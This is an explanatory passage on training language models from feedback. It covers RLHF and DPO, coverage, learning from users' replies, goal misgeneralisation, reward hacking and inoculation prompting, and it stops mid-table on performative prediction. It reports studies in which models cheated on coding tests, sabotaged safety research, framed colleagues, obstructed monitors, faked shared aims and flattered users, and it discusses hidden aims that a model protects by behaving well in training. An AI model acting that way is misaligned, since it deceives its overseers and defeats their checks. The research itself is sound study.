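The small language models that learned from simulated caregivers received scores for their own words. Developers train much larger chatbots in a similar way, using people's comparisons of answers. The model can keep writing new answers during this training while the human judgements stay fixed, so some parts of the process can be interactive while others are not.

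### Two ways to use the same comparisons

In RLHF, developers usually fit the reward model r to people's comparisons using the formula given earlier for error-prone judges. They then look for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer written by the policy, and π_ref is a reference model, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It is 0 when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty.

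The best policy has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, show how direct preference optimisation (DPO) follows from this. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x), so any policy implies a reward, and developers can fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels out. If people preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

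−log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability.

Basic DPO uses only observational data. RLHF is partly interactive because the model writes new answers, and both the reward and the KL penalty depend on them, but the reward model still relies on the old human judgements. In online DPO, the model writes new pairs of answers and a judge picks the better one in each pair. This adds new information about people's preferences only if the judge is a person or has information that the original comparisons lacked.

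### Three answers, two of them compared

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt: A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B 49% of the time each and C 2%. People compared only A and B, and preferred A 73% of the time. Under the formula for error-prone judges, this makes A's reward 1 unit higher than B's. The table compares two policies, with β = 1 and a reward model that scores A at 1 and both B and C at 0.

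| Probability of A, B and C | DPO loss (lower is better) | RLHF objective (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 72%, 27%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 7%, 3%, 90% | 0.58 | −3.14 |

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B have changed relative to each other. Both policies make A about 2.7 times as likely as B, so they have the same loss, although the second almost always gives C, which nobody judged. The KL penalty differs between them because it is calculated from the policy's own answers and grows as soon as the policy starts giving C more often.

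DPO training starts from the reference model, so the policy won't necessarily drift towards C. But a network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so changing the probabilities of A and B can change C's as well. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) discusses the common observation that DPO lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The probability they lose has to go to answers outside the data. This can help if the network generalises well and finds a better answer than either, but it can also make a bad answer more likely.

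RLHF has a weakness here too, because the reward model has to estimate C's score. The best policy gives C 18% of the time if the estimate is 3 and 62% of the time if it is 5. Exploiting errors in the reward model's estimates is called reward hacking.

### How much do the data have to cover?

Song and colleagues formalized this problem in a theorem about coverage, which measures how well the data represents the answers a policy might give. If the reference model generated the data, coverage depends on the largest value of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). For a policy that always gives C, that value is 1/0.02, or 50. Global coverage requires a single limit on this ratio to hold for every possible policy, while partial coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

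Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage. Without it, training can produce a policy with an RLHF objective of minus infinity, even if the reward it implies is accurate on average for answers like those in the data. In the example, this could happen if the reference model never gave C. For RLHF, partial coverage is enough if the reward model's scores stay between fixed limits −R′ and R′, because the KL divergence of the best policy is then at most 2R′/β. Assuming such limits is reasonable because developers often clip or rescale rewards, but the guarantee is weak if the limits are wide.

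Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, attribute the difference to online methods' ability to explore good answers missing from the data. In Song and colleagues' proof, however, the new answers help by keeping the policy near the reference model, and the proof doesn't depend on finding better answers. Song and colleagues tested this by adding a KL penalty to DPO, calculated from new answers that nobody judged. On a summarising task, the penalty lowered a 2.8-billion-parameter model's KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised its win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge, from 44.4% to 50.5%. A model can therefore benefit from its own outputs even without feedback on them, although full RLHF still had a higher win rate on this task.

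### Do new answers help when the judgements are old?

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled comparison of online and offline training. They used a model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judges to label the pairs in four public datasets. Smaller models then learned with the same loss, either offline from the labelled pairs or online from new pairs of their own answers, ranked by a preference model trained on the labelled pairs. The online version generally did better at the same KL divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on two.

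The researchers then tested whether the online version did better because it saw a wider range of answers. They saved all its training data and gave them to an offline learner, shuffled because the original order would have produced exactly the same model. The offline learner did little better than before on three datasets, but nearly caught up on the fourth, from Chatbot Arena. Slight shuffling did no harm. Shuffling doesn't change the range of answers in the data, so range can't explain why the offline learner still did worse. As in the experiment with yoked Atari players, the results suggest that answers are most useful when they are close to what the model currently writes.

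Tang and colleagues also trained the offline learner on better answers, taken from the fully trained online model, but it improved only slightly on its starting point. Data from a model close to that starting point worked better.

When Tang and colleagues used the models to predict which of two recorded answers the judge preferred, the offline models were right 60–70% of the time and the online models slightly less than half the time. Yet the online models wrote better answers. Predicting what a judge prefers is a form of goal attribution, and here a model's accuracy at it was a poor guide to how well the model wrote answers the judge preferred.

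In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse how coverage changes as a model learns. Suppose C is the best of the three answers, and the reference model produces it with a probability of 2%. If that model writes two answers to each prompt, about 4 pairs in 100 will compare C with another answer. If the first round of training raises C's probability to 20%, about 32 pairs in 100 will. The model then learns much more about C in the second round, and each further round can start from better data.

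To reduce the error to ε, on-policy DPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to ln(1/ε), while a learner that only has data from the original model may need a number proportional to 1/ε². For an error of 0.01, these terms are about 4.6 and 10,000, before multiplying by the coverage and other constants. The proof assumes a simple kind of policy and large enough batches. It also assumes that a judge who knows the true preferences labels every new batch, so the proof doesn't explain why Tang and colleagues' online models improved with a fixed preference model. Kim and colleagues also describe a way to choose informative answers in advance that needs only two rounds, so repeated sampling from the latest model isn't the only solution.

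### How can training help without new information?

A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling new answers doesn't add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy under ideal conditions. The main condition is that each reward model under consideration corresponds to exactly one policy, and vice versa.

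In practice, they found a clear gap between offline and online training when they trained Pythia language models to summarise text, using DPO for both to keep the training method the same. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each text, a reward model ranked them, and training favoured the top one over the bottom one. The reward model had the same starting point and training data as the offline policy, but GPT-4o still preferred the online model's summaries. A round of online training also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

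Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations:

- More training examples could make the search for a good policy easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts had almost no effect.
- A stronger pull towards the reference model can't explain the whole gap, because both versions used the same regularisation.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data, but online training still improved the offline model when all the data came from one policy.

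They favour the explanation that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. An apprentice who sees bowls of soup in pairs may soon learn that the cook prefers the clearer one. Working out the recipe from those pairs is much harder, but once he knows the test, he can practise until his soup passes it. Similarly, a reward model may learn a simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well by some simple rule, while DPO has to search among all policies. Ng and Russell made a similar case for inferring a reward instead of copying actions.

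Two results support this explanation. The reward models were better than the DPO policies at predicting preferences in new comparisons and at picking good summaries from a set. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked summaries about as well as one the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. The evidence is indirect, and the explanation should apply less to tasks where a good answer is as hard to recognise as to produce.

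### When fixed data do as well

Offline training can match online training when its data are already close to what the model writes. Swamy and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write all the pairs of summaries and GPT-4o choose the better summary in each. Offline DPO on these pairs did roughly as well as one round of online DPO from the same starting point. This makes sense because both methods trained on the same model's summaries, and the offline one used GPT-4o's judgements directly instead of a reward model's approximation of them. But adding a round of online DPO after offline DPO still helped.

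DPO also has faults unrelated to where the answers come from. Hu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, DPO and similar losses can't improve a model on prompts where it does badly without making it worse on some where it was already ideal. They propose a loss that avoids this problem, and it beat DPO-based methods in their tests. So when DPO does worse than reinforcement learning, the cause may be the loss rather than the fixed data. A difference in loss doesn't explain the results of Tang and colleagues or Swamy and colleagues, who used the same loss both online and offline.

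Training on a model's own outputs is also limited, because a judge cannot reward the best answer if the model never writes it. Zhao and colleagues point out that outside data can introduce behaviour that a model does not yet produce reliably, while on-policy training improves what it already does. The small conversational models described earlier learned more from old conversations than from rewards for their own replies.

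### Staying close to the original model

Training a model on its own outputs also tends to change it less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on three language tasks and one robot task. They used no KL penalty, and the reward was whether the answer or action succeeded, so this was not preference training. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on unrelated tasks. At similar levels of success on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all their old abilities, while the fine-tuned ones lost much more.

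Training a model on its own correct outputs can change it less than training it on correct answers from elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to identify handwritten digits as odd or even, and accepted any digit with the right parity as an answer. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original network gives "4" a probability of 60%, "2" 30% and "3" 10%. If training keeps only the network's own correct answers, the probabilities become 67% for "4" and 33% for "2", and the KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.9), or 0.11. Fine-tuning on records that always label this picture "2" also makes the network right every time, but the divergence is log(1/0.3), or 1.20.

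In general, discarding a model's wrong answers gives the policy that diverges least from the original among all those that always succeed. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, whichever training method they used. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models.

They then tested whether the difference came from learning from wrong answers, which reinforcement learning makes less likely and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. An offline preference method that contrasted correct answers with incorrect ones from another model behaved like ordinary fine-tuning. Training on the model's own outputs therefore mattered more than including negative examples.

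But the model doesn't have to collect the data itself. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible change. Fine-tuning on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on outputs from a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network. Nobody can calculate the ideal labels for most real tasks, but sampling from the model is a practical way to get close to them. The language models in these experiments had only 3 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in much larger ones.

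### Users' replies as evidence

Preference training usually relies on paid judges who compare answers to other people's questions. The person who asked knows more about what she wanted, and her next message may reveal some of it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* uses GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages asked for another attempt and gave feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. Another 5% repeated a request without feedback, and only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. The rest started a conversation or moved on to a new request. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages asked for another attempt and gave feedback.

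The paper's first method has a model rewrite its answer using the user's feedback, then uses DPO to make the rewrite more likely than the original. The second method also works when the user gave no feedback. A language model summarises the user's preferences from earlier conversations, and a reward model uses the summary to rank 64 new answers. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had OpenAI's o3 compare the Llama model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking into account what o3 could infer about each user.

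| Training | How often o3 preferred the answer to ChatGPT's |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original Llama model | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Rewards that ignored the user's history | 47.9% |
| Rewards based on the user's history | 51.3% |

Both methods helped, and ten human judges also preferred the trained models to the original about three times out of four. However, most of the improvement didn't depend on what the user had said. Rewriting without the feedback gained 13.8 points, and including the feedback added another 5.7. The users had been replying to ChatGPT, but the researchers replaced its answers with new ones from Llama before training, so a complaint may not have fitted the answer it was paired with. This could have made the feedback look less useful than it is.

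Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use replies without a reward model or rewritten answers. They rely on the model's ability to understand a complaint once it has read it. If x is the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's next message, the training signal for each token yᵢ is

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

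Suppose the model drafts a work email that starts with "Hey", and the user asks for a more formal version. If the model gave "Hey" a probability of 0.30 before the request and 0.03 after taking it into account, the training signal is log(0.03/0.30), or −2.3, and training makes "Hey" less likely in similar emails. Words that suit a formal email get a positive signal. The model infers the user's aim from the reply, and training leads it to pursue that aim in later drafts, before the user replies to them.

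Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 saved conversations from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, and the model also improved on tests of harder prompts, creative writing and knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at maths and coding. Two versions of Olmo 3 improved only a little. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B to copy the answers in the conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9. Many of those answers came from older and weaker models, so the users' replies were better training data than the answers.

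### Saved conversations, live loops and noise

The tests with real people's messages all used saved conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained models on live conversations, but with other language models playing the users. One simulated user liked short, casual summaries that a beginner could understand. The trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Another model learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones.

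These results show that the method can quickly follow a consistent preference, but real users are less consistent, and the same model played the user and judged the results. The coding assistant described earlier learns from real users in a live loop, but through rewards.

Replies are also noisy. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* lists low-quality prompts, harmful feedback and feedback that contradicts earlier requests. Its rewriting method gained 23.4 points in the user-based evaluation when reward models were used to filter the data, but only 2.5 without filtering. The filter removed rewrites that scored lower than the original answers, so part of the larger gain may come from the reward models rather than from users' replies. Training on data from 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount of data from only ten.

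Kleine Buening and colleagues' method was less sensitive to noise, though its gains were smaller to begin with. After training on randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7, but fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on the harder prompts. If a user follows a draft email by asking for 27 × 4, the question has little bearing on the email, so the training signal is close to zero. But the method can't distinguish a useful correction from an attempt to make the model break its rules.

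Silence is harder to interpret than an irrelevant reply. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback ended after the first answer, so the researchers had to leave them out. Someone who asks for a soup recipe and never writes back may be using the recipe or may have given up and looked elsewhere.

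## Which goal does a model learn when it is trained by reward?

Users' replies leave some doubt about what people want. In a video game, the designer can choose a goal and reward only that. Even then, an agent can earn high rewards throughout training but learn to pursue a different goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its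 skills in new circumstances but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

The agent's success rate can hide this fault. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way often ran straight past the randomly placed coin, but still got it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava.

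Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Suppose an agent that always runs to the end touches a randomly placed coin 55% of the time. If every coin is at the end, this agent earns 10 points a level, the same as an agent that seeks the coin. If 2% of the coins are placed at random, it averages 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91 points, while the coin-seeker still earns 10. The difference is less than 1%, but training can now favour the coin-seeker.

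Acting therefore helps a learner tell two goals apart only where the environment rewards them differently. Training doesn't have to cover every such case. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later found coins anywhere in it. But agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept relying on its location until Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over quite a large area.

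When training doesn't distinguish between two goals, which one a model learns depends on what the network learns most easily. In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although its training had never favoured colour over shape.

Two parts of the same agent can learn different goals. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which predicted future reward. The critic predicted the most reward next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept going right all 114 times, even though this took it away from where the critic's predictions were highest.

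### Does reward itself become the goal?

The CoinRun agent pursued neither the coin nor the reward for getting it. Some researchers nevertheless expect very capable systems to pursue reward for its own sake. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that this doesn't follow from how reinforcement learning works, because reward only strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses Turner's example of a system that learns to pick up rubbish. If seeing rubbish nearby triggers a grabbing movement and a reward follows, training strengthens that response. It would strengthen a desire for reward only if that desire had helped cause the movement.

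On this view, a robot that later discovers a button for giving itself rewards may not be inclined to press it. Langosco and colleagues make a related comparison with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love.

One reply is that language models are trained on text about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning starts, so thoughts about reward may already be there for it to strengthen. Another is that the argument doesn't cover every kind of agent. For example, a program that predicts the reward from each possible plan and carries out the one with the highest prediction pursues predicted reward by design.

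Another reply is that more varied training should favour an agent that works out what earns reward, because it can do well in new tasks, while a collection of narrow habits may earn high rewards only in familiar ones. *The behavioral selection model* accepts this but lists two alternatives that could earn just as much reward: a well-chosen mixture of narrower motives, and a hidden long-term aim that the system protects by behaving well in training. If the reward is flawed, the motive the developers wanted may earn less than any of these. For example, a model that cares only about writing correct code loses reward whenever a faulty test requires incorrect code.

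Rewards earned in training can't distinguish these possibilities, but further interaction might. Developers could credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something useless, which they would then train it not to do. A model that wants reward should accept, while one that wants to keep its influence should refuse, because accepting would lead developers to change it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the account leaves out how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them, which is an important influence.

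### Cheating on a test and what follows

Reward hacking includes exploiting flawed tests as well as errors in a reward model. A model might pass tests by copying the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem. This behavior doesn't show that the model has learned to seek reward, since it may simply have learned to make tests pass.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning such exploits could lead to much wider misconduct. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the experiment. Anthropic's researchers told a model about the exploits, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents added to its training, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training,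 where the exploits worked. Models that learned to use the exploits also misbehaved in unrelated tests. According to Jose and Stastny, these models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to get past them. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. They measured misalignment by averaging ten scores, including how often the model tried to frame a colleague or obstruct a monitoring system. In the five runs where the model learned to cheat, it scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

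Golechha and colleagues got less consistent results with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the exploits, but even the most misaligned of these runs misbehaved in only 4.0–6.4% of cases, averaged over six tests. When the Olmo models learned about the exploits from documents instead, the average was 5.7–12.8%. Most of the increase came from one test, in which a model could frame a colleague. One model did so 65% of the time but misbehaved in no more than 5.5% of cases on the other tests listed. The largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned in a setting that combined documents and hints.

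The effect is therefore real in some models, but rewarding cheating does not always produce it. Golechha and colleagues also trained an Olmo model on insecure code, the original method for producing broad misalignment from narrow training, and this raised its average by only about 4 percentage points. Some open models may be less prone to this kind of generalisation, whether the training uses rewards or examples.

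Learning one exploit can also make a model more likely to use others, without leading to anything like sabotage. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

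### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt to try to prevent harmful generalisation. Jose and Stastny told their model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat and was rewarded for the same acts, but its misalignment scores stayed very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. In Anthropic's experiment, inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the remedies for wider misconduct. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used it in high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

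The method can also confine the cheating itself to the training prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated almost every time when the prompt included an instruction pointing to the loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed that instruction.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains the method as a way to account for the behaviour in the prompt, so that training has less to change in the model. If y is the rewarded answer to a request x, the prompt accounts for

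A = log π₀(y | x, inoculation prompt) − log π₀(y | x, neutral prompt)

where π₀ is the model before this training. Suppose the model cheats with a probability of 0.01 under the neutral prompt and 0.5 when the prompt permits it. To make cheating certain, training has to raise its log probability by log(1/0.01), or 4.6, in the first case and by log(1/0.5), or 0.7, in the second. The prompt accounts for the difference of 3.9.

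This predicts that a prompt works better if it makes an untrained model more likely to show the behaviour. Anthropic reports a noisy correlation of this kind, and says that longer training sometimes weakens the method. The prompts tested in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour before training, perhaps because the model refused.

Replications have found mixed results on how well inoculation works. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt with one Olmo model, and the highest misalignment on two of their tests came after training with inoculation prompts. They ran each version only once, so chance may have strongly affected the results. Africa and Holmes also cite work by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking.

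### What the prompt leaves behind

A model can behave well after inoculation and still misbehave when its context resembles the training prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under a prompt that asked for obviously incorrect answers, then asked it unrelated questions. When they repeated the training prompt, about 22% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had trained on another model's wrong answers, and 12% if it had trained on its own. Training on its own answers also removed the misalignment under similar prompts that asked for obvious or correct answers. This on-policy training substantially reduced the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B.

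In other experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the trigger could be an instruction not to do what the training prompt had asked. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similar behaviour in models that learned to associate misconduct with an invented "quarantine" token. The misalignment score on familiar kinds of test was 0.21 without a cue, 0.51 with the word "quarantine" and 0.38 with "sandbox". Prompts that negated the original one often still triggered misconduct. If the models had simply learned that cheating was acceptable under certain conditions, saying that those conditions did not apply should have stopped it.

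Whether a prompt brings back suppressed behaviour seems to depend on how the model represents the prompt internally. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the effect was stronger when a prompt put the model in an internal state close to the one from training. Similarity between internal states predicted the effect better than similarity in wording or meaning, although the evidence is only correlational.

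Africa and Holmes tried to make the trigger inaccessible. They taught a model a new token for the unwanted behaviour, used that token as the training prompt, and removed the token before giving users access to the model. In a Qwen model trained on dangerous sports advice, typing an English description of the behaviour produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after an ordinary form of inoculation and 0.1% of the time after the new method. In at least some models, the method only hid the behaviour. An attacker with access to a Gemma model's parameters could find prompts that brought much of it back, though the same attack failed on Qwen. The method also worked on reward hacking but not on sycophancy or harassment.

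Part of the benefit of inoculation may come from repeating the same prompt with every training example, rather than from the permission the prompt gives. A model may learn to show the behaviour only when that prompt is present. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that even irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about Venus or an instruction to be a perfume designer, sometimes suppressed a behaviour. In an experiment with examples of reward hacking, rephrasing the inoculation prompt thousands of times removed most of its effect on broader misalignment. But irrelevant prompts did not suppress behaviour in every experiment, so repetition of a fixed prompt explains only some of the results.

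*Inoculation Adapters* provides further evidence that permission is not the whole explanation. Its method replaces the prompt with a small set of added parameters that produce the unwanted behaviour during training. These parameters include no statement that the behaviour is acceptable, yet the method can still limit what the model learns.

### Does earlier reading change what reward does?

If a model has learned from text that cheats tend to be malicious, rewarding it for cheating may also make it more malicious. Changing the text should then change the effect of the same reward. Jose and Stastny tested this with about 19,000 synthetic documents that said reward hackers prefer to answer ethical questions in a consequentialist way, judging acts by their results. Learning to cheat then made the model markedly more consequentialist. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone.

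This is good evidence that associations from text can influence what a model learns from reward. But the models did not always adopt the interpretation in the documents. In Jose and Stastny's main experiment, the models trained on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment after learning to cheat, higher than any of the models trained without those documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that adding a new association is easier than overriding one from pretraining, which used far more text. The documents may even have strengthened the old association by mentioning cheating so often.

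A simpler explanation is that training only makes some of the model's existing behaviours more likely. Suppose a model's answers come from a mixture of three characters, as in the persona account. If training keeps only answers that cheat, each character's new share is proportional to its old share multiplied by its chance of cheating.

| Character | Share before training | Chance of cheating without permission | Share after training |
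|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98% | 1% | 46% |
| Cuts corners | 1.5% | 50% | 35% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 80% | 19% |

The malicious character's share rises from 0.5% to 19% although nobody rewarded malice. If permission makes all three characters cheat 80% of the time, their shares don't change. Reweighting could therefore explain both the wider misconduct and the benefit of inoculation. Text could still have an influence, because the model learned from it which characters exist and how likely each is to cheat.

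Some results fit this explanation well. Golechha and colleagues' GPT-OSS models had been trained on text about the exploits, but never learned to use them during reward training unless the prompt described them. A model has to try an exploit before reward can make it more common. But reweighting can't fully explain what every learner learns. The CoinRun agent started as an untrained network with no habit of running to the end of a level, so training had to build that habit from much simpler tendencies. Long training may also build new habits from simpler ones in a language model.

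It is also unclear whether reward strengthens whole characters or narrower habits. If it strengthens whole characters, that would explain why Jose and Stastny's models got worse on most measures at once. But Golechha and colleagues found that a model could cheat on nearly every coding task and frame a colleague, yet behave well on most other tests, which fits better with narrower habits.

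## What happens when the learner can change the people who judge it?

When people judge a learner, it can raise its score by changing what they believe or want, as the apprentice did by oversalting everything until the diners liked it. A model that cheats on a coding test, by contrast, leaves the test unchanged. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that a learner causes in its own data.

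A learner's effect on the people who judge it can be harmless or even intended. A collision alarm that works well makes drivers brake, so the collisions it predicts don't happen. The effect becomes a problem when a system is supposed to serve people as they are but can score better by making them easier to serve. A news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning its readers' tastes, but also by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict.

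### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if that learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. An incentive can be present but hidden because the training method never connects the behaviour with its later benefit. A different training method may reveal it, even if the score stays the same.

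Their first test has a learner predict two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, and the second has a variance of 1. The first normally has a variance of σ², but its variance drops to 0 if the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5. The loss is the squared error, so the intended answer is to predict 0 for both. If the learner predicts p for the second number, its expected loss on that number is

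1 + p²

Predicting just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the loss, but it also ensures that the first number is 0 at the next step, which removes a loss of σ². Shifting the data reduces the total loss whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. With σ² = 1, a learner that always predicts 0 for both numbers loses 2 per step in total, while one that keeps its second prediction just above 0.5 loses about 1.25.

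Ordinary gradient descent passed this test. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the current loss, which pulls the second prediction towards 0, and the benefit of a higher prediction arrives only at the next step. Population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, often failed when the population was large. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 does better in the next comparison, so the method copies it, even though its own updates didn't favour that prediction.

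In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises its present reward by 0.5 and lowers its next reward by 1. The agent is supposed to consider only the present reward, so it should defect. Agents trained with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method, learned to defect. Agents often learned to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training or a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised reward over several steps.

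Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed in 10 of 30 runs without a second layer, but only from a specially arranged starting point. This failure resembles the barometer example. When an agent that mostly repeats itself cooperates, it has usually cooperated on the previous move too, so cooperation is correlated with rewards that the previous move earned.

To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment. If a learner gives up some reward to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. In both tests, context swapping reduced undesired behaviour to nearly the level seen without population-based training, though small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

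Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Because these effects were built in, the simulation can't show that real recommenders change their readers, but it shows that the training method affects how much change occurs. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also made users' interests change faster and further. Among recommenders with over 60% accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Swapping probably failed because the copies of the simulation became different from one another, so what a learner had learned about users in one copy could be wrong in the next.

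### Predictions that influence the outcome

*Performative Prediction* studies the same loop in statistical terms. A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss ℓ on those data:

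PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model makes this risk as small as possible, so it benefits from any change that makes the data easier to predict. A performatively stable model θ_S has the lowest loss on the data it produces, treating those data as fixed:

θ_S = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ_S)

Retraining a stable model on new data would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. A feature x is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. The number ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the coin. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2 and x is 1, this gives:

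| Model | Predicted chance of heads | True chance of heads | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
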